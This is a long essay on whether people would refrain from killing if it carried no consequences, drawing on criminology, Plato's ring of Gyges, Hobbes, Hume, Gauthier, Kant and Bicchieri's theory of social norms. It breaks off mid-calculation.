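# Would people refrain from killing if it carried no consequences? Morality, social norms and the restraint of harm

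## What "no consequences" removes, and what might still restrain a killer

Moral philosophers have long asked whether people would refrain from killing if they could do it without punishment, retaliation or disgrace. Plato raised the question with the story of the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. Criminologists and psychologists have since turned parts of it into testable questions, such as how far the threat of punishment prevents crime and how people come to follow rules when nobody is watching. The question is now also relevant to artificial agents, meaning AI systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal, because they can learn human rules without necessarily having the fears and feelings that help humans keep them.

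Suppose two colleagues competing for one senior post are walking alone on a cliff path in thick fog, and one could push the other over the edge. Everyone would take the death for a fall, and the survivor would get the post without ever being suspected. The motive is fairly ordinary. *Human nature, mating motives may lead to murder, book theorizes* (2005), a University of Texas at Austin press release on a book by the psychologist David Buss, lists losing to another man at work or in love among the common triggers of killings by men.

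### What secrecy takes away

Killing ends the victim's life, and it normally has serious consequences for the killer too. The state may imprison or execute him, the victim's family may take revenge on him, and people who hear about the killing will shun him. He may also feel guilty for the rest of his life.

Prison, revenge and disgrace are all sanctions, meaning penalties that other people impose on someone for breaking a rule. States impose legal sanctions, while informal sanctions consist of disapproval, exclusion or revenge. Both kinds depend on somebody knowing about the offence, so neither would apply on the cliff path. Repealing the murder laws would remove only the legal sanctions, and a known killer could still face revenge from the victim's family. In practice, informal sanctions often depend on legal ones. The Norwegian legal scholar Andenaes (1966), in *The General Preventive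 Effects of Punishment*, pointed out that friends and neighbours often learn of an offence only through the arrest and trial, so an offender who escapes the police generally escapes informal sanctions too.

Whether "no consequences" also removes guilt is less clear. In *Utilitarianism*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill called guilt the "internal sanction" of duty, a pain that comes with violating it. A strict reader could therefore insist that guilt is a consequence, like prison, and must be removed too. But then the question becomes whether a person without a conscience would kill for a promotion, and the answer to that is fairly obvious. Mill's account suggests a way to avoid this problem, because it separates remorse, which follows the act, from an earlier reluctance. In people with well-cultivated moral feelings, he wrote, the pain rises into "shrinking from it as an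 impossibility". An imagined drug could prevent remorse, but the promise of that drug would not obviously stop someone from shrinking from the killing in the first place.

The no-consequences case still includes guilt, because no other person imposes it and concealment doesn't remove it. Some of that guilt may really be fear. Mill thought that conscience as people actually have it is mixed with associations from sympathy, from love, "and still more from fear".

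The phrase "no consequences" can mislead because it means only no consequences for the killer. The victim still dies, whether or not the hypothetical also removes guilt. A man who refrains from killing a colleague because the colleague would die is responding to the most serious consequence of the act.

### Five possible restraints

Fear of sanctions is the most obvious thing that might hold the man back. Deterrence restrains people through the sanctions they expect, and if nothing else restrains him, he pushes. But Andenaes noted that deterrence depends on the risk as the potential offender calculates it, and he suspected that many law-abiding people set it too high. A man who refrains may simply not trust the fog to hide him, since nobody in real life can be sure of the perfect secrecy that a thought experiment can stipulate.

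He might instead be conforming to a social norm, which is roughly a shared rule that people prefer to follow on condition that others follow it and expect them to do the same. The prediction is less clear in this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes accounts on which people follow norms only as a means to something else, so they stop complying once the reward, punishment or social expectation is removed. Perfect secrecy removes the punishment but leaves much of the expectation. The man still knows that people at his firm do not kill their rivals and think he shouldn't either. The fog removes his restraint if he cares about what they would say to his face, but not if he cares about acting as they do. In the second case, he would be more likely to push after learning that other people had started killing their rivals.

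An internalised norm is one that a person learned from others and now follows for its own sake, even unobserved, so its restraint should persist in the fog. In an influential model by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any norm a person acquires automatically gains a motivating force of its own. On this model, that force can be strong enough for suicide bombers to override their instinct for self-preservation. But other motives can outweigh it, as when a diner feels the pull of the norm that prescribes a 20 per cent tip and leaves nothing anyway. If the man on the cliff path has internalised a norm against killing, he probably won't push, though this is less certain if the prize is a fortune.

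Moral conviction is the belief that an act is wrong whatever the local rules say. It often comes with concern for the person who would suffer, which can include outcome aversion, or distress at the suffering an act will cause. Moral beliefs tend to motivate people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* contrasts them with mathematical and factual beliefs, which seem to have no intrinsic connection to action. On the cliff path, conviction gives the same prediction as an internalised norm, so people easily confuse the two, but the predictions differ when the rules change. Suppose the whole country announced that killing rivals for senior posts was acceptable. A man with only an internalised norm might adjust in time, whereas one who thinks killing wrong in itself, or who cares about the colleague beside him, would have the same reason not to push as before. Even so,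 he can stop caring about the colleague if he hates him, and his conviction can favour pushing if he has persuaded himself that the colleague deserves it.

The last possible restraint is action aversion, which is distress at performing a harmful kind of act, even when no harm will result. Shoving a man may be hard to do in itself, even in secret. But this distress depends on the method, so a killer restrained only by action aversion might be unable to push him yet still be able to loosen a bolt on the handrail.

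An ordinary person probably has all five restraints at once, so the mere fact that they don't kill doesn't show which one stopped them.

### Most people, tempted people and the killing rate

People who argue about this are often answering different questions: what restrains most people, what restrains the few who are seriously tempted to kill, or what keeps a society's killing rate low. The answers may differ.

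Sociologists commonly say that upbringing restrains most people. In *Is Punishment Necessary?*, Toby (1964) argued that people who have absorbed their society's moral norms cannot commit crimes because it would conflict with their self-image, and that only the unsocialised weigh the pleasures of crime against the punishments. He added that this was no reason to disband the police. In *Do people comply with the law because they fear getting caught?*, the criminologist Per-Olof Wikström and colleagues argued similarly that most people obey the law because they do not see crime as an option, and that threats of punishment matter mainly for those who regularly consider it. Their data came from young people in Peterborough and covered shoplifting, theft from cars, vandalism and assault. Extending the result to killing is a guess, though it seems a fairly safe one.

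People do think about killing, however. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, a paper on a questionnaire about violent thoughts, cites an early survey in which 68 per cent of American undergraduates admitted to ever having had a homicidal thought. A team in Zurich asked only about the past 30 days. The University of Cambridge reported that about 25 per cent of the 17-year-old boys and 13 per cent of the girls had fantasised about killing someone they knew, and that by age 20 the figures were 14 per cent of men and 5.5 per cent of women. *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues, 2025) followed the same cohort to age 24. Violent thoughts kept declining among the men and levelled off among the women, and those who had more at 17 tended to have more later.

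Far fewer people plan a murder than think about one. Among 5,726 Chinese adolescents in *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation*, 9.9 per cent reported murderous thoughts, 2.8 per cent plans, 1.3 per cent preparations and 0.6 per cent attempts. The figure for attempts is hard to take literally, since it equals 600 per 100,000, more than a hundred times the world's annual homicide rate. Many of these teenagers were probably using the word loosely. The steep drop from thoughts to plans is more believable. Something stops most people early on, but the survey cannot show what, because these adolescents had police, parents and classmates around them.

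Andenaes identified at least three things that restrain people who are tempted: moral inhibitions, fear of what their associates will think, and fear of punishment. Secrecy removes the two fears but not the moral inhibitions. Mill thought morality had no hold on people who lack moral feelings except through external sanctions.

Two student surveys give some indication of how many people would behave differently without the threat of punishment. In *Identifying Deterrable Offenders*, the criminologist Greg Pogarsky asked 412 undergraduates whether they would drive home after drinking, and sorted them by how they responded to threats of punishment. He classed 62 per cent as deterrable, 21 per cent as "acute conformists", who comply without needing the threat, and 8 per cent as incorrigible. tutor2u's *Aggression*, a set of study notes, describes a 1985 exercise in which a psychologist asked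 229 students what they would do if they were certain that nobody would detect them or hold them responsible. Raters judged 36 per cent of the answers antisocial, and robbing a bank was a typical criminal answer. Students' written answers are weak evidence of what they would do, and neither drink-driving nor bank robbery is much like killing.

The split for killing would surely look different. Andenaes quoted the criminologist Leslie Wilkins, who remarked that the average housewife needs no deterrent against poisoning her husband but may well need one against shoplifting. But Andenaes also cited the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde's observation that poisonings became rarer once chemists could detect the poison and help identify the poisoner. The observation is old, and other things may have changed in the same years. If Tarde was right, though, some would-be poisoners weighed the risk of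 being caught, which ordinary people supposedly never do when it comes to killing.

The killing rate depends heavily on such people. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2014), in *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime*, drew that figure from the conviction records of 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. It covers all violent crime, of which killing is a small part. Andenaes used an imaginary city to show how this kind of concentration affects the argument. The city's million men commit 100 rapes a year, and the number rises to 1,000 when the government stops treating rape as a crime. A psychologist could rightly conclude that the law had hardly mattered, since 999,000 men still refrain without it, but anyone responsible for public safety would be equally right to see a catastrophic tenfold increase.

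Killing could rise tenfold even if nearly everyone still refrained from it. The United Nations' *Peace, justice and strong institutions* puts the world homicide rate for 2024 at 5.1 victims per 100,000 people, with regional rates ranging from 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia to 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean. At the world rate, a city of a million people has 51 homicides a year. If that number rose tenfold and each victim had a different killer, 999,490 residents would still kill nobody. Evidence that nearly everyone would refrain is therefore not evidence against a tenfold rise, or vice versa.

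### How a restraint begins and what keeps it going

What sustains a restraint now may differ from what first taught it. A child may brush her teeth because her father scolds her, and still brush them at forty when he no longer does. People may likewise learn not to kill through punishment, then no longer need the threat of it to hold them back. Andenaes thought that fear and moral teaching could make obeying the law habitual, so that people no longer see illegal acts as real options even when the risk is zero. So even if people learn not to kill through sanctions, it doesn't follow that they would kill without them.

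The habit might not last, however. Andenaes thought that if the penalties disappeared, perhaps only a few people would give in at first, but people of weaker character would see them get away with it and follow, and the effect might spread in a chain reaction. The reason Toby offered, drawing on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, was that people who resist a temptation want to feel that resisting was worth it, and seeing the courts punish those who gave in reassures them. On this view, punishment helps maintain the norm even among people who don't need the threat of it.

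This matters for the cliff path because a secret killing is a different test from a lawless country. In the fog, one man dies, nobody learns that it was murder, and everyone else's norms stay as they were. In a country that had stopped punishing murder, people would see killers go unpunished, and their norms could change. A man who would refrain on the cliff path today might push someone after living in that country for ten years.

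Mill believed that moral feelings are acquired but still natural, like speaking and building cities, which people also have to learn. In his view, external sanctions and early impressions could attach these feelings to almost anything, however absurd or harmful. But a wholly artificial attachment tends to dissolve once people start to analyse it, unless some natural sentiment supports it. Ordinary sympathy for other people gives a norm against killing a good deal more of this support than a dress code has.

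An internalised norm against killing is both a social norm and part of a person's inner morality, so the popular question of which one stops people from killing relies on a false choice. People learn the norm from their community, and it then influences them even when nobody is watching. The two may overlap further. Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, considers whether internalised norms have their own basic kind of motivation, and finds that nobody has yet made a convincing case that they do. If they work through ordinary emotions instead, the norm against killing may draw much of its force from the same sympathy and horror that people have in mind when they talk about inner morality.

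A useful way to identify what keeps someone from killing is to ask what would remove the restraint. If it disappears along with the sanctions, it was fear. If it remains without sanctions but disappears once the community changes its mind about who may be killed, it was a norm. Any restraint that remains after that no longer depends on other people's rules, even if the person first learned it from them.

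## Philosophers on justice without fear of discovery

The ring of Gyges frees its wearer from sanctions that depend on discovery and changes nothing else about him. Plato has his brother Glaucon tell the story in Book II of *The Republic*, a dialogue written in Athens in the fourth century BC. Glaucon wants Socrates to show that justice, which here means not wronging other people, is worth having for its own sake as well as for its results. Glaucon has never heard anyone show this, so he argues the opposite case as strongly as he can, while insisting that he doesn't believe it.

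### Glaucon's argument

Glaucon begins by arguing that justice originated in an agreement. He says that doing wrong is naturally good for the person who does it, but that suffering wrong is a greater evil than doing it is a good. People who have experienced both, and who can't do wrong without suffering it, agree to give up both. Their agreement becomes law, and they call whatever it requires just. Justice is therefore a compromise between the best position, doing wrong unpunished, and the worst, suffering wrong with no power to retaliate. Anyone strong enough to do wrong safely has no reason to join the agreement and "would be mad if he did".

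The ring makes a weak man strong in this sense. A shepherd climbs into a chasm after an earthquake and takes a gold ring from a corpse. He finds that turning its setting towards his palm makes him invisible. He gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Like the cliff path case, the original story is about killing for a prize. The secrecy isn't complete, though, because the queen knows what happened, and after the murder the shepherd is safe mainly because he is king.

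Glaucon next imagines two rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He says nobody has such an "iron nature" that he would stay just. Both men would take what they liked from the market, and sleep with or kill anyone they wanted. Glaucon concludes from this that the just man was just only because he had to be. People who saw somebody leave such a ring unused would privately think him an idiot, but they would praise him in public for fear of what others might do to them.

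This contains a prediction, that anyone who could safely do wrong would do it, and a claim about reasons, that such a person would be right because injustice pays better. Davis (2017), in *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism*, an honours thesis on this debate, treats the first as a question about what motivates people and the second as a question about what justifies their actions. How wearers of the ring behaved would not settle whether they were right. Even if they all acted alike, they might kill because they were badly mistaken about what is good for them, or refrain only because they were squeamish.

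The prediction is the weaker half of Glaucon's argument. He supports it with a legend about one shepherd, and it follows from his account of the compromise only if everyone thinks wrongdoing is good for them and acts accordingly. Even his brother Adeimantus, who argues the same side, makes exceptions for people with a divinely inspired hatred of injustice and for people who know the truth about it. Adeimantus also complains that parents praise justice for the reputation it brings. If they had taught from the start that injustice is the greatest evil a soul can contain, he says, everyone "would have been his own watchman". He is describing an internalised norm, which he thinks would restrain even someone who had the ring. Psychologists have since tried to test the prediction in laboratories, with much lower stakes than murder.

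Glaucon tests whether people have reason to be just apart from the reputation it brings. He imagines a perfectly unjust man whom everyone believes to be just, and a perfectly just man whom everyone believes to be unjust. The unjust man gets office, a good marriage and money, while the just man is whipped, racked and finally impaled. Socrates has to show that the just man is still happier.

He does not need to show that much about the ring. A man who has it keeps his good name whether or not he uses it to kill, so the only question for him is whether he would be better off as a killer.

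### Socrates on the order of the soul

Socrates takes most of the remaining dialogue to reply. In Book IV he divides the soul into reason, spirit (roughly, pride and anger) and appetite. In a just person, reason governs with the support of spirit, and the appetites obey. Injustice is a kind of civil war among the three. Socrates compares justice to health, arguing that if nobody thinks life is worth living with a ruined body, even with plenty of food, drink and power, it makes even less sense to ruin one's soul to gain a throne.

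Book IX applies this to the tyrant, who has done what the ring would let anyone do. He has more wants than anybody and can't satisfy them, so Plato calls him "truly poor", and "all his life long he is beset with fear". But fear of enemies is fear of sanctions, and an invisible man has much less of it, so the disorder is the only reason left not to use the ring. In Book X Socrates decides that he has made his case for being just with or without the ring, and only then restores the just man's rewards from gods and men.

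In his 1963 article "A Fallacy in Plato's Republic", the American philosopher David Sachs identified the main weakness in Socrates' argument. Glaucon asks about justice in the ordinary sense, which forbids theft and murder, but Socrates answers with an inner condition, the well-ordered soul. To connect the two, he must show that a person with a well-ordered soul will not steal or kill, and he mostly just asserts it. His list of things such a person would never do includes robbing temples, betraying friends and committing adultery, but not murder, and Glaucon accepts it without asking why.

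A disciplined man whose appetites never got out of hand might calmly kill one king after long thought, then rule moderately for thirty years. Defenders of Plato can reply that reason, properly understood, loves what is good and so would never choose murder to gain a crown. That may be true, but Glaucon could fairly object that this reply builds the love of justice into the definition of reason, when he wanted Socrates to defend that love.

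### Hobbes's Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that reasonable actions are the ones that serve a person's own preservation and benefit. Justice means keeping covenants, which are agreements that involve trusting somebody to do their part later. In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a character Hobbes calls the Foole accepts all of this and then asks why he should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him.

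The Foole's example is again the murder of a king, this time by his son and heir, who then inherits the crown. The Foole says people may call this unjust, but it can't be against reason if it gets the heir what he wants. He means a case where the gain is so large that the killer can afterwards ignore both the reproaches and the power of other men. The heir escapes punishment because he is too strong, much as the shepherd did once he had the throne.

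Hobbes replies that an act can be foolish even if it turns out well, because its reasonableness depends on what the agent could foresee. Nobody can survive alone among enemies, so everyone needs allies. Someone who breaks faith with his allies, and thereby declares that he thinks this reasonable, can stay in a society only if its members fail to see what he is. They may well fail, but he can't count on it, so he is risking his life without good grounds for expecting to get away with it. The heir will probably fail, and if he succeeds, he teaches others to take the crown from him in the same way.

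This is decent advice for most would-be usurpers, but it depends on the odds of exposure, which vary. Suppose the crown is worth 10 to the heir and exposure would mean a loss of 100. He then gains on average by killing the king whenever the chance of exposure is below one in eleven. Hobbes can reply that real people underestimate that chance, but this reply fails for the owner of the ring, whose chance of exposure is zero. Hobbes's argument also depends on the word "declare", which doesn't apply to someone who kills in secret.

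Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan* leaves him little else to say on this point. *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head*, a commentary on the chapter, calls the line between the Foole's views and Hobbes's own "very fine indeed", since the Foole uses Hobbes's own principle of self-interest against him. Hobbes did think that some people are just for better reasons than fear. He says they have a "nobleness or gallantness of courage" that makes them scorn to live by fraud or broken promises, but he considers it rare and doesn't base his argument on it.

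Hobbes's answer also covers fewer killings than it seems to. He holds that nothing, including killing, is unjust where no state exists to enforce covenants. The heir does wrong because he owes his king obedience, so the argument does not apply to killing a stranger to whom nobody owes anything.

### Hume's sensible knave

A century later the Scottish philosopher David Hume described a more moderate version of the Foole. The "sensible knave" in the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, but he breaks the rule whenever a dishonest act would enrich him without noticeably damaging society. Hume had just argued that virtue serves the interest of the virtuous person, and he admits that justice may be the exception.

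Hume then concedes that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be "a little difficult to find any" that would convince him. A man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and Hume expects him to behave accordingly.

Hume mostly describes people other than the knave. Decent people, he says, feel an antipathy to treachery that no profit can outweigh, and they need peace of mind and a good opinion of themselves to be happy. He adds that knaves tend to get greedy and give themselves away, which repeats Hobbes's reply and fails for the same reason. But he also says that even a knave who is never caught has made a bad bargain, because he has traded his character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". That point doesn't depend on discovery, so the ring doesn't refute it, but it gives a reason only to someone who minds losing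 his character. Davis sets this kind of reply aside for that reason, since a defence of justice for self-interested people is too easy if it simply lists being just among their interests.

Hume's knave is a swindler, and Hume would probably have expected far fewer people to be like him if he had been a murderer. Killing a man plainly hurts someone, whereas a single fraud may do no very visible harm. Hume thought that everyone has some benevolence, "some particle of the dove, kneaded into our frame" along with the wolf and the serpent. He argued that even if this benevolence were too weak to move a finger, it would still tip the balance when nothing else was at stake. His argument implies that almost nobody will kill for no gain, but it leaves open what people will do for a large gain, such as a throne.

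### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier sought an argument for justice that would persuade even someone with no benevolence. In *Morals By Agreement*, Gauthier (1987) starts with people who care only about satisfying their own preferences, and argues that they would do best to become trustworthy. A later chapter is titled "The Ring of Gyges".

Two prospectors who plan to share a remote camp for the winter can illustrate the argument. Each can leave the other in peace or kill him in his sleep for his gold, and nobody will ever investigate. Killing a partner who trusts you is worth 3, and a peaceful winter together is worth 2. If neither trusts the other, each spends the winter alone behind a barred door, which is worth 1. Trusting a partner who then kills you is worth 0. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, a doctoral thesis that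 analyses Gauthier's argument step by step, labels these payoffs *t* for temptation, *c* for cooperation, *d* for defection and *s* for sucker.

Each prospector gains by being ready to kill, whatever the other man does. He gets 3 instead of 2 if his partner is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if his partner is also ready to kill. But if both men reason this way, each gets 1 instead of the 2 he would have got if both were peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

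Gauthier responds by asking what kind of person it is in one's interest to be. A straightforward maximiser always takes the act with the best expected result for himself, so he would kill a sleeping partner if he gained by it. A constrained maximiser keeps to a joint plan if two conditions hold. First, if everyone followed the plan, she would do at least as well as if everyone went their own way, and she would get close to a fair share. Second, given how likely the others are to do their part, she expects to do better by keeping to the plan than she would if nobody cooperated. With people she expects to betray her, she behaves just like a straightforward maximiser.

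If people could read each other's dispositions perfectly, constrained maximisers would do better than straightforward ones whenever they had anyone else to cooperate with. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. A constrained maximiser gets *c* when she meets another and *d* when she doesn't, for an average of *rc* + (1 − *r*)*d*. A straightforward maximiser always gets *d*, because nobody who knows his disposition will share a camp with him. When half the prospectors are constrained, the constrained ones average 1.5 and the others get 1.

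Real people are only partly readable, or "translucent" in Gauthier's word. They misjudge each other, but they do better than chance. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, summarises what follows: others are more likely to take you for a constrained maximiser if you really are one, and people whom others take for constrained maximisers get more chances to cooperate. Whether this is worth the risk of misjudging a killer depends on two more probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained people recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained person wrongly trusts a straightforward maximiser who has read her correctly. The average payoffs are then:

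Constrained: *d* + *rp*(*c* − *d*) − (1 − *r*)*q*(*d* − *s*)

Straightforward: *d* + *rq*(*t* − *d*)

Both types start from *d*, the solitary winter. The constrained person adds the gains from successful partnerships and subtracts the losses from trusting the wrong man. The straightforward maximiser adds what he gets from the people he fools. Constraint pays when the upper line is larger, which rearranges into Gauthier's inequality:

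*p*/*q* > (*t* − *d*)/(*c* − *d*) + (1 − *r*)(*d* − *s*)/[*r*(*c* − *d*)]

With the prospectors' payoffs, the right-hand side becomes (1 + *r*)/*r*. If constrained people recognise each other nine times in ten and are fooled by an impostor one time in five, then *p*/*q* is 4.5.

| Share who are constrained | Constrained average | Straightforward average | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.02 | 1.08 | 6 |
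| 50% | 1.35 | 1.20 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 1.32 | 2.25 |

The tipping point is two in seven, or about 29 per cent. Below that, there are too few honest partners to make up for the murderers.

With these numbers, being murdered is only slightly worse than spending a winter alone, which favours Gauthier's argument. If *s* is −10 instead of 0, the tipping point rises to about 81 per cent. The argument therefore works best for small betrayals. When misplaced trust is fatal, it needs either a very honest population or people who are very good at judging character.

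### Why the ring defeats the argument

Gauthier's argument gets further than Hobbes's. A constrained maximiser in the prospectors' camp does not kill her sleeping partner, even though nobody will ever investigate. She gained her place in the camp because others could see her character, so being able to hide the killing makes no difference to her. For Gauthier, the risk is in effect that people will detect the disposition behind an act rather than the act itself, and they can often do so before anyone acts.

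But Glaucon's perfectly unjust man hides that too, since everyone believes him to be just. If nobody can tell the two types apart, a constrained person is as likely to trust an impostor as an honest partner, so the ratio of *p* to *q* is 1. The inequality requires a ratio above 2 even when almost everyone is honest. If constrained maximisers trust everyone, they average 2*r* while the impostors average 1 + 2*r*, which is always one point more. If they trust no one, everybody gets 1 and constraint brings no advantage. A ring that hid only actions would not affect Gauthier's argument, but one that also hid its owner's character would defeat it.

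The argument faces a problem even without the ring. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh describes the argument as having two stages. The first is that acquiring the moral disposition is rational because of its benefits, and the second is that acting on it is rational once somebody has it. Mintoff notes that a critic can accept the first stage and deny the second. The prospector needed to be trustworthy in October, when he was looking for a partner. By January he has one, asleep on the other side of the stove, and it isn't obvious why the disposition that helped him find a partner should still guide him.

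The first stage also has problems. Mintoff points out that if two constrained people will each cooperate only when they expect the other to, they may both wait forever. The simplest repair is to have each cooperate with anyone she believes to be a constrained maximiser, but this makes the definition of a constrained maximiser circular. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument works only for a single rational chooser who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everybody is choosing a disposition at once, nobody can treat *r* as fixed. When Gauthier looked back on the book in 2013, he no longer described rational cooperation as constrained maximisation.

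The core argument's most serious gap, when applied to killing, is that it doesn't protect everyone. Koons observes that it supports trustworthiness in exchanges that benefit both sides, which is less than justice. The prospector spares his partner because partners are useful. But a sick old man who wanders into the camp with a bag of gold has nothing to offer as a partner and will never be able to refuse cooperation, so nothing in the inequality counts against killing him.

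### The mandarin

In Honoré de Balzac's novel *Le Père Goriot* (1835), Rastignac, a poor law student in Paris, asks his friend Bianchon what he would do if he could get rich by killing an old mandarin in China by willpower alone, without leaving Paris. Rastignac attributes the puzzle to Rousseau, but its likelier source is Chateaubriand, who asked readers in 1802 whether they would wish a man in China dead to inherit his fortune. Rastignac has a practical interest in the answer because another lodger at his boarding house has offered to arrange a young man's death in a duel, which would make the victim's sister an heiress for Rastignac to marry.

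The mandarin case removes the fear of sanctions, as the ring does, but it also weakens other restraints. Gyges had to be in the room with the king. Rastignac's murderer neither touches nor sees his victim, so he makes no violent movement that could trigger action aversion and has very little to prompt his sympathy. If something still stops him, it is probably moral conviction or an internalised norm.

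Hobbes and Gauthier give Rastignac no reason to spare the mandarin, who can neither retaliate nor cooperate. Hume gives him some reason, because he thought that moral feeling extends to everyone, so that hearing of cruelty in any country or age arouses some repugnance. But Hume also thought that such feelings are often weaker than ambition, so they might not restrain someone as ambitious as Rastignac.

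Adam Smith, Hume's friend, considered a similar case in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith wrote that a humane European would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China, but would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. Yet the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save his finger. Smith attributed this restraint to conscience and a love of what is honourable in one's own character. He ruled out benevolence because the man has so little of it for people that far away.

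Bianchon jokes that he is already on his thirty-third mandarin. When pressed to be serious, he decides to let the man live because he wouldn't gain much from the money. He expects to be content as a provincial doctor, and happiness feels the same whether it costs a fortune or next to nothing. This is Hume's point about toys and gewgaws, and it gives Bianchon a reason to spare the mandarin only as long as his tastes stay modest.

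### Kant's reply

Immanuel Kant would have thought that Bianchon reached the right verdict for irrelevant reasons. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguishes doing something because it is a duty from merely doing what duty requires. His example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but his reason for doing it would disappear if cheating became profitable. Kant holds that a duty doesn't depend on what a person wants or stands to gain. Secrecy, distance and the prospect of a fortune change how the murder would affect Rastignac, but his duty not to commit it doesn't depend on them.

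For Kant, the reason not to kill the mandarin lies in the mandarin himself. Kant held that a thing has a price but a person has a dignity that nothing can replace, and that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Anyone who kills a man for his money uses him for a purpose he could not possibly share. This argument fits the case better than Kant's more famous test, which asks whether you could will that everyone act on your principle. That test works well for lying promises, because if everyone made them, nobody would believe them and they would stop working. But killing would still work however many people did it, as the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard pointed out in the 1980s.

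Kant doubted that experience could show with certainty even one case of someone acting purely from duty, and he didn't claim that people would in fact pass up the fortune. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he imagines a man whose ruler orders him, on pain of death, to give false evidence against an honest person. Kant writes that the man may not dare to say what he would do, but must admit that he could refuse, because he knows that he ought to. In this case the punishment is for doing right, but the same reasoning applies to the ring. Even if Glaucon's prediction were correct about every person alive, it would not refute Kant's claim about what they ought to do.

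The usual objection is that Kant hasn't shown why his duty should matter to somebody who doesn't care about it. The British philosopher Philippa Foot made this objection in 1972 by comparing morality to etiquette. The rules of etiquette also apply to people regardless of what they want, yet someone who sees no point in them can break them without being irrational. Foot thought that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it is guilty of villainy but not of inconsistency. Kantians answer that he is inconsistent, because he treats his own humanity as a source of reasons but denies that anyone else's is one. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answer succeeds, and about whether someone who sincerely judges an act wrong must feel any motivation to avoid it.

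### Reasons and predictions

Hobbes gives the man on the cliff path a reason not to push his colleague for as long as he doubts that the fog will hide him. Gauthier gives him a good reason to have become trustworthy before the walk, when the colleague was deciding whether to come. That helps explain why the colleague is probably safe with him, but it is doubtful whether it still gives him a reason not to push once they reach the edge.

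Hume's reply is almost entirely a prediction that most people would be too repelled to kill, and that argument could not sway the few who wouldn't be. This makes it the most useful reply for estimating how many killings would happen without sanctions, though Hume offers no figures and bases his confidence on his reading of human nature.

Socrates and Kant both offer a reason not to kill that holds even in perfect secrecy. Socrates would tell the man that pushing will wreck his own soul. This answer oddly puts the man's soul before the victim's life, and it depends on a link between murder and inner disorder that Plato never established. Kant would tell him that his colleague's life is not his to use. Kant's is the only reply that makes the victim the reason and applies equally to a man who feels nothing for him, though it doesn't guarantee that the man won't push.

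## How social norms work and how they are enforced

Gauthier's prospectors don't kill each other because each benefits from being someone others trust. A social norm could prevent killing in a different way. If a prospector believes that the others don't kill their partners and think it wrong to do so, he may simply prefer not to kill his own. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri developed this idea in detail, and her account explains fairly precisely what happens to a norm when nobody can enforce it.

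### What makes a rule a social norm

Bicchieri sets out her definition in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Take an office with a coffee tin and a rule that anyone who pours a cup puts in a pound. The rule is a social norm there if enough of the staff fit this description:

- They know the rule and know when it applies.
- They have a conditional preference for paying: they would rather pay than not, but only while they hold the two beliefs that follow.
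- They believe that enough of their colleagues pay (an empirical expectation).
- They believe that enough of their colleagues think they ought to pay (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that those colleagues might reward or punish them.

A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it. If the staff come to think that everyone else has stopped paying, they will stop too, but they would start again if they expected others to pay.

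People also differ in how much their compliance depends on what others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that small changes in these differences can have large effects. Suppose that one man in a camp of 100 will kill whatever the others do, a second will kill once he knows of one killer, a third once he knows of two, and so on. All 100 will end up killing. If the second man had needed two examples instead of one, only the first man would have killed. Andenaes's chain reaction could work like this, and two societies with nearly identical people could end up with very different killing rates.

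The two expectations can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an experiment by Bicchieri and Erte Xiao in which people divided money with a stranger who had no say in the split. Some learned both what earlier participants had done and what earlier participants thought people ought to do. When one message suggested generosity and the other selfishness, only the message about what others had done affected how people divided the money.

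Secrecy affects people differently because they follow norms for different reasons. Bicchieri distinguishes people who fear punishment, people who want to please, and people who accept that others are right to expect them to comply. Only the last group has a reason to comply when nobody will ever know.

An experiment by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez suggests that many people don't follow a fairness norm when others can't tell whether they broke it. One player proposed how to split $10, and the other could accept or reject the offer. Rejection left both with nothing. The proposer could offer an even split, keep $8, or let a coin decide between the two. Most players believed that others considered both the even split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when the other player would know they had done so. When the other player couldn't tell a coin toss from a deliberate choice,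 the most common choice was to keep $8.

### The norm as a formula

Bicchieri also expresses the theory as a formula for how much a person values an outcome. For two players it is:

*U* = π − *k* × (what a breach of the norm costs its victim)

Here π is the player's ordinary payoff, and *k*, which is zero or greater, is how sensitive he is to the norm. The loss from a breach is what the victim would have got if the other player had complied, minus what the victim actually gets. With more than two players, the formula uses the largest loss that any breach causes to someone other than the player who committed it.

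In the prospectors' camp, killing a trusting partner was worth 3, a peaceful winter together 2, a winter alone behind a barred door 1, and being murdered 0. Now add a norm against killing a peaceful partner. A murder costs its victim 2, so one prospector's values become:

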